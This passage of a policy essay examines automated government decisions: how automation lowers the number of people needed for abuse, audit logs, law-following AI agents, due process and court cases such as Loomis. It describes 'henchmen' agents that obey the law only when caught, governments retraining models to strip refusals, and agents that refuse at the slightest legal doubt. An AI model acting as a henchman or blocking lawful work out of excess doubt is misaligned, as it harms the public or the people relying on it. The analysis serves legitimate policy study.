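Automation can also make an improper order easier to carry out by reducing the number of people who must cooperate. Suppose the order needs ten officials, and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing or telling a reporter. The chance that all ten go along is about 35%. If software replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 81%. The 35% figure is probably too low, because real officials don't act independently and a leader will look for the most willing ones, but two willing people are still easier to find than ten.

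### Why a machine might be harder to abuse

Supporters of automation point out that officials already abuse their discretion, usually without anyone noticing. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms remove unwanted variation in officials' decisions and can avoid the mental shortcuts that mislead people, though he warns that they can also reproduce discrimination. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) want governments to decide case by case whether to automate, comparing the machine with the people it would replace rather than with perfection.

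Consistent decisions also make abuse easier to prove. If a published rule says that two people should get the same result and they don't, somebody has to explain why. Individual judgements are much harder to compare. Software can also keep better records than officials do. Exposing the bias in Florida's speeding tickets took location data from drivers' phones, whereas ICE's scoring records showed exactly which numbers had changed. But a government may withhold such records, and researchers had to sue to get ICE's.

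The two sides also fear different abuses. An officer who dislikes a group can do moderate harm for years, and thousands of officers can do so at once. A leader who controls an automated system's criteria might abuse them less often, but could use them against people trying to vote that leader out, which makes the abuse harder to correct.

Goldsmith asks why central control should count as dictatorship if the president is elected, the AI obeys the law, and nobody elected the officials. Rozenshtein answers that people should imagine the same power in the hands of the party they oppose, and that a balance between president, Congress and civil service may express voters' wishes better than the president alone. His answer depends on a view of democracy that no experiment could confirm. Still, voters have a practical reason to want limits on presidential power, because they can't predict who will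 win the next election.

### One order under three systems

Suppose a president wants the tax agency to audit 500 people who gave money to a rival's campaign. Many of them have complicated finances, so auditors will often find a real mistake, and each audit will look legitimate on its own.

If human officials choose whom to audit, the president needs help from the commissioner and then from the managers who assign cases. Any of them can refuse, as Walters did. But a willing commissioner could pass the names down a few at a time, with a plausible reason for each. A donor who complained would have the same difficulty as the defendants in *Armstrong*, because there would be no list of people with similar returns whom the agency had not audited.

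Now suppose a secret model ranks the returns. The president's appointee tells an engineer to add points for something many of the donors have in common, such as large gifts to certain charities. The auditors receive the files and believe the computer chose them for good reasons. The engineer could still refuse or go to the press, but almost nobody else would know enough to object. The government could even cite the computer as proof that politics played no part. The critics of automation are right about this system, and what happened at ICE suggests that the danger is real.

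In the last version, the agency publishes its criteria. It audits every return that scores 90 or more, and a lottery picks one in 200 of the rest. Every audit, including any that officials open by hand, goes into a log held by a body outside the executive. American campaign donations above a small amount are public, so that body can match donors to audits. If 10,000 of the rival's donors scored below 90, the lottery should pick about 50 of them. If officials also audit the 500 people on the president's list, and all 500 are in that group, the log will show nearly 550 audits. The log would also reveal favours, such as not auditing a friend of the president who scored 95.

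The president could instead change the published formula to select the donors' charities, but would have to do so in public. The log's main weakness is that it reveals the audits only after they have begun, while Walters stopped them beforehand. It also can't detect a criminal investigation that another agency opens, and it relies on someone having the power to act on what it shows.

No case in this area has tested such a system as directly as Nixon's list tested human refusal, so the case for the system's benefits rests partly on prediction. Customs records from Madagascar do show that a fixed rule can expose officials who depart from it.

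Random selection needs the same openness. The IRS audits some returns at random to measure compliance with tax law. In 2022 the public learned that this programme had picked returns filed by James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had often attacked. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the IRS's inspector general, examined whether the selection was random. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the inspector general had found no misconduct but was still looking into how the IRS chose its seed numbers, the starting values for a computer's random draw. If the IRS had taken its seed from a public lottery, outsiders could have checked the draw.

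### Software that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to refuse to break the law, however much their boss would gain. They contrast these with "henchmen", agents that obey the law only when getting caught would hurt their boss more than the offence would help. They would keep agents out of certain government roles unless someone had shown that the agents reliably follow the law.

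They use the example of a prison warden to explain why they don't rely on lawsuits. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI, because the relevant civil rights law applies only to a "person" and some states are immune from claims for damages.

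A law-following agent should refuse a White House order to audit 500 named donors. Since 1998, it has been a crime in the United States for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, so the agent wouldn't need much legal skill to recognise the order as illegal.

The edited formula is a harder test. An agent that handled one return at a time would see only a high score, with nothing in the file to show that somebody had raised it to punish an opponent. To catch the edit, the agent would need to see the pattern across thousands of returns, and perhaps the instructions to the engineer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related point that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that an act may be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale.

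A government could also remove the refusal by retraining the model. Rozenshtein points out that Meta made DOGE's model but couldn't stop the government from using it, because anyone can download it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments entrust AI agents with power only after verifying that the agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it. Someone outside the executive would have to repeat that check after every change to the model.

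### Who decides what is illegal?

An AI agent that refuses illegal orders has to decide what the law means. If it relies on its own reading, it might adopt an interpretation no court would accept and apply it throughout the government. *Law-Following AI* considers having the agent predict what a court would decide. This ties the agent to human judges, but many legal questions inside the executive never reach a court. The designers would also have to exclude some accurate predictions, such as that a bribed judge would approve the order.

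The president's own lawyers are a poor alternative because they can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and an agent that accepted all of these interpretations would never refuse an action the lawyers had approved. But O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an agent to reject such interpretations without intruding on the president's constitutional authority.

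Giving judges the final say also concentrates power, because a single district judge could change how every government AI agent behaves. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns more generally that AI could make legal doctrine centralised and brittle. Human officials often disagree about what a statute means, which is unfair to some people but limits the damage from any one mistaken reading.

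Designers also have to decide how strictly an agent should follow the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and that perfect compliance is probably the wrong standard for many laws. An agent that refused to act whenever it had the slightest legal doubt could stop a government from doing useful work.

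It would be more practical to begin with a short list of orders that almost everyone agrees are illegal, such as a White House request to audit a named person. The agent would refuse these and send doubtful orders to a human lawyer. It could record each refusal directly in the outside log, which would replace some of the whistleblowing lost when a government has fewer employees. O'Keefe and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility of AI that reports automatically to Congress, but only as a research question.

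### Auditing officials instead of replacing them

A program can also check officials' decisions without making them. A tax agency could let its staff choose whom to audit, then have a program look for suspicious patterns. A commissioner could still refuse an improper order to audit someone, and one who obeyed would leave evidence.

Donors tend to be richer than other people, so officials may have good reasons to audit them more often, and a fair comparison has to account for this. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure unjustified disparities, intended or not. Applied to taxes, this would mean estimating how much unpaid tax each return is likely to conceal, then comparing audit rates between the two candidates' donors whose returns have the same estimate.

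Adjusting for everything else in the file can hide the abuse. Suppose officials targeted people who had given to a certain charity because most of them supported the rival candidate. If an analyst compares only people who gave to that charity, both candidates' donors will seem to have been treated the same. Statisticians call this included-variable bias.

Mistakes do less harm in this role. If the program wrongly flags an official, an investigator reads some files and finds nothing, whereas people received demands for thousands of dollars because of Robodebt's errors. But the program can't stop an abuse before it happens, and it works only if officials record the returns they passed over as well as those they chose.

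Using AI to monitor officials could also make them more obedient to the president. A program that finds managers who audit too many donors to the president's rival can just as easily find those who audit too few, and a president who wanted loyal staff could use that information. Chinese judges may face similar pressure if their superiors see every warning about an unusual sentence. The results should therefore go first to the legislature's auditors, and to any taxpayer who challenges an audit in court, rather than to the officials' political superiors.

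## What do notice, appeal and human review add?

A log of audits can show that a government is targeting its opponents, but it does little to help someone who has just received a wrong bill. That person needs a way to contest the decision. In American law, due process usually requires the state to give its reasons and hear the person's response before it takes their liberty or property. Automation can make both steps harder, because the notice may not explain how the program reached its result and the official who hears the response may assume that the computer is right.

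### What a claimant needs

Suppose a benefits agency pays only people who earn less than $1,000 a fortnight. A waiter earns $600, but his restaurant has just been sold, and the old and new owners both report the same $600. The agency's software adds the two reports to get $1,200 and stops his benefit. The agency sends him a letter saying that he no longer qualifies "because of your income".

He can't do much with that letter. If it listed the facts the program used, he would see two employers listed and spot the mistake. If it also stated the rule, he would know that his real wages are within the limit. He also needs a reviewer who can change the result, not a call-centre worker who can only read it out. And he needs time, because winning after three months would help him little if he had lost his flat a month earlier.

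Some penalties can wait for the appeal more easily than others. Postponing a fine does little harm, but letting a drunk driver keep a licence for months is dangerous. In that case the agency could suspend the licence at once and hear the appeal within days.

*Technological Due Process* (2008), an early article on these problems by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, proposes that every automated system keep an audit trail. The trail would record each fact, who entered it, and each rule the program applied to reach its decision. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record. Citron describes caseworkers who typed in their own conclusions from what claimants told them, so an official at a later hearing could not check what a claimant had said.

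### Better hearings or better machines?

To fix hearings, Citron proposed training hearing officers about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without checking it. She also proposed requiring any officer who relied on a computer's finding to explain why in detail.

Citron also criticised how American courts decide what procedures someone is owed. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the person's interest and the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose a child loses medical cover worth $3,000, and an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the program. A court that looked only at this child would refuse to pay for the expert. But if the expert found an error that affected 2,000 children, correcting it would be worth $6 million. Citron argues that courts should count these later benefits to other people.

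Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that a general right to have a human decide one's case is not justified. People can decide worse than machines. Flint, Michigan, for example, had a very effective program for finding defective water pipes, but dropped it under pressure from residents and went back to relying on people, who found far fewer. Huq would not let machines make decisions with a moral element, so they would not decide many court cases. Elsewhere he suggests a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that avoids flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards.

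The waiter would find that right hard to use. He can prove that he has one job, but he can't inspect a model's training data, so a regulator or a large group of claimants would have to do it for him.

Huq is still right to be concerned with the whole system, because appeals can add errors as well as remove them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved, and persuading fallible reviewers to raise them. The same can happen with fines. Suppose an agency fines 10,000 drivers, 500 of them wrongly. If one in five of the wrongly fined drivers and one in ten of the others appeal, reviewers see 100 wrong fines and 950 correct ones. If they judge 90% of each group correctly, they cancel 90 wrong fines and 95 correct ones, so the number of wrong outcomes rises from 500 to 505.

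That total treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Most people would let 95 guilty drivers off to spare 90 innocent ones. But another 410 innocent drivers still pay, and better hearings would hardly help them because 400 of them never appealed. They need someone to find and correct whatever produced the wrong fines. An agency therefore needs both Citron's hearings and Huq's checks on the whole system.

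Appeals may also have value beyond making decisions more accurate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on research showing that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions when the authorities explain them. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, want agencies to adopt new tools only when the tools strengthen the agency's legitimacy. But acceptance alone is a risky goal, since a courteous hearing that never changes anything could reconcile people to a bad system. Abiri guards against this by asking for an impartial reviewer, published deadlines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result.

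### Two secret formulas in court

American courts have reached different conclusions about penalties that depend on a secret formula. Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose use in Florida ProPublica later criticised, rated him high-risk. The judge cited this rating as one reason for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

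Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS score was accurate because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. Loomis had been able to check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him, and to argue that the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence, and later said that it would have been the same without COMPAS.

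In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court limited how judges may use the risk score. It can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Reports that include the score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, that it may overrate the risk from minority offenders, and that it needs regular monitoring. In a concurring opinion, Justice Abrahamson added that judges must put their reasoning about the score on the record.

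The following year, teachers in Houston, Texas, did better. Their school district rated them with a formula that compared their pupils' progress in tests with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS, the company that owned the formula, would not reveal it even to the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had more access to the code than any teacher, but could not reproduce the scores. The district accepted that mistakes could occur, but did not promptly correct a score when somebody found a mistake in it.

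In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that using secret scores to fire them violated due process. Earlier rulings entitled them to know the reason for losing their jobs in enough detail to show any error, and nobody could show an error in a secret score. The case began in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017), and ended in a settlement. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, said the district had to stop using the scores to fire teachers because it had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

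Two differences explain most of the contrast. The Houston district gave low scores as its reason for ending some contracts, while the Wisconsin judge had several reasons. The Texas court described Loomis's score as a "non-determinative factor". Loomis could also check the facts about himself, whereas a Houston teacher's score depended partly on the test results of pupils across Texas. The Texas court also had less to decide, since it only allowed the claim to proceed.

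The Wisconsin court's distinction is weaker than it looks. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he could not find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. A judge who says a score made no difference may be sincere but mistaken. The ruling also gives agencies a way to keep a formula secret, by having an official supply a second reason for the decision.

A third case supports the Houston approach. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. A contractor's secret formula cut her public funding from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in her family home. The court objected that the state had neither disclosed the factors in the formula nor given reasons specific to her.

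### The rules in Europe, Britain and Australia

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists exceptions for decisions that are required by a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. The last exception lets a legislature automate fines or benefits. The regulation does not cover criminal investigations.

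Officials can't avoid Article 22 by approving whatever the computer produces, because the regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency might break the law if its officials nearly always followed a risk score.

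A second ruling, in February 2025, requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. A company that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Under a rule like that, a judge would have had to weigh Northpointe's interest in secrecy against Loomis's interest in seeing the formula.

Regulators have begun to impose large penalties under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. The fine will make other companies careful, but it came years after the drivers had lost income.

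The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Agencies will have to tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. They will also need overseers who understand the system's limits, can override it and watch for automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules.

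Britain has loosened its version of Article 22, the EU rule that prohibits significant automated decisions, with exceptions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For the waiter, the difference between the two systems may be small, because a statute could authorise the agency's program under either, and it matters more to him whether the safeguards work.

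In 2023, Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a general law on automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and code that independent experts could examine. The government agreed and began consulting on a law in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information. The waiter could learn from such a policy that the agency uses a program, but not that the program had counted his job twice.

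### Do human reviewers notice mistakes?

All these laws rely to some extent on a person to catch the machine's errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that its form of oversight works, and then to win public approval.

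Later reviews of the evidence reach similar conclusions. Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) cite many studies in which people relied too much on a model's advice, even when it was wrong. Explanations often made people more willing to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. The waiter needs an explanation to find the mistake, but a reviewer who doesn't know how many jobs he has may find the same explanation convincing.

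Reviewers don't always defer to algorithms, however. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. The researchers did not find this pattern among civil servants, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination. Bail judges, too, often overrode their risk scores, and their decisions were usually worse when they did. Deference therefore seems to depend on the job, so an agency should test its own staff.

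An agency could test its human reviewers by planting errors. If a supervisor mixes 50 files with known mistakes into a month's work and the reviewers catch only 10, their approval is weak evidence that a decision is correct. The agency could then give reviewers more time, or hide the AI's answer until they have reached their own, and repeat the test.

Another idea is to give reviewers only the cases in which the model is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues measure this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is

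H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's estimated probability of "yes". H is zero when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would send a reviewer every case with a probability between about 32% and 68%.

A model is often less certain about groups that are rare in its training data. If uncertain claims go to a human reviewer, and the model is unsure about 10% of claims from one group and 30% from another, members of the second group are three times as likely to wait for a human decision and to depend on the reviewer's views. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding the model's uncertain predictions from the reviewer could be unlawful discrimination in Britain. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they don't know whether this would improve decisions.

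### When review brings discretion back

A reviewer with the power to correct a mistake can also do someone a favour. Suppose a city automates its speeding fines so that officers can no longer let their friends off. If an official can cancel a fine on appeal without explanation, the city has moved that discretion from the officers to that official. The friends can still get off by writing a letter, and the official may also be kinder to drivers who write well or seem respectable.

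Appeals can be rare even when they usually succeed. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of America's public health insurance for older people. About 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all refusals, but it's hard to believe that everyone who accepted a refusal had a weak case. An agency could estimate how many wrong decisions go unchallenged by reviewing a random sample of those that nobody contested.

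To guard against favours, reviewers should have to give written reasons whichever way they decide. ICE's supervisors had to explain themselves only when they overrode the detention tool, which made agreeing with it the easier choice. Citron's proposal has the opposite effect because it makes officials justify relying on the computer. A reviewer who has to explain both kinds of decision can't save work by choosing one of them. The city could publish the reasons without drivers' names, so that a driver whose appeal failed could look for similar appeals that succeeded.

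Reviewers can invent reasons, so the city should also assign appeals at random and publish how often each reviewer cancels a fine. If two reviewers decide 500 appeals each and apply the same standard, their rates will usually differ by only a few percentage points. If one cancels 40% and the other 20%, they are applying different standards, and a supervisor can read their files to find out why. Comparing rates for different groups of drivers could reveal a bias that all the reviewers share, though the rates may also differ because the groups have different grounds for appeal.

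Reviewers' findings should also change the rule. If they cancel 50 fines because a tree hid a speed sign, the city should cancel the fine of every driver who passed that sign while it was hidden, including those who never appealed. Australia's government failed to do this when people won their appeals against Robodebt.
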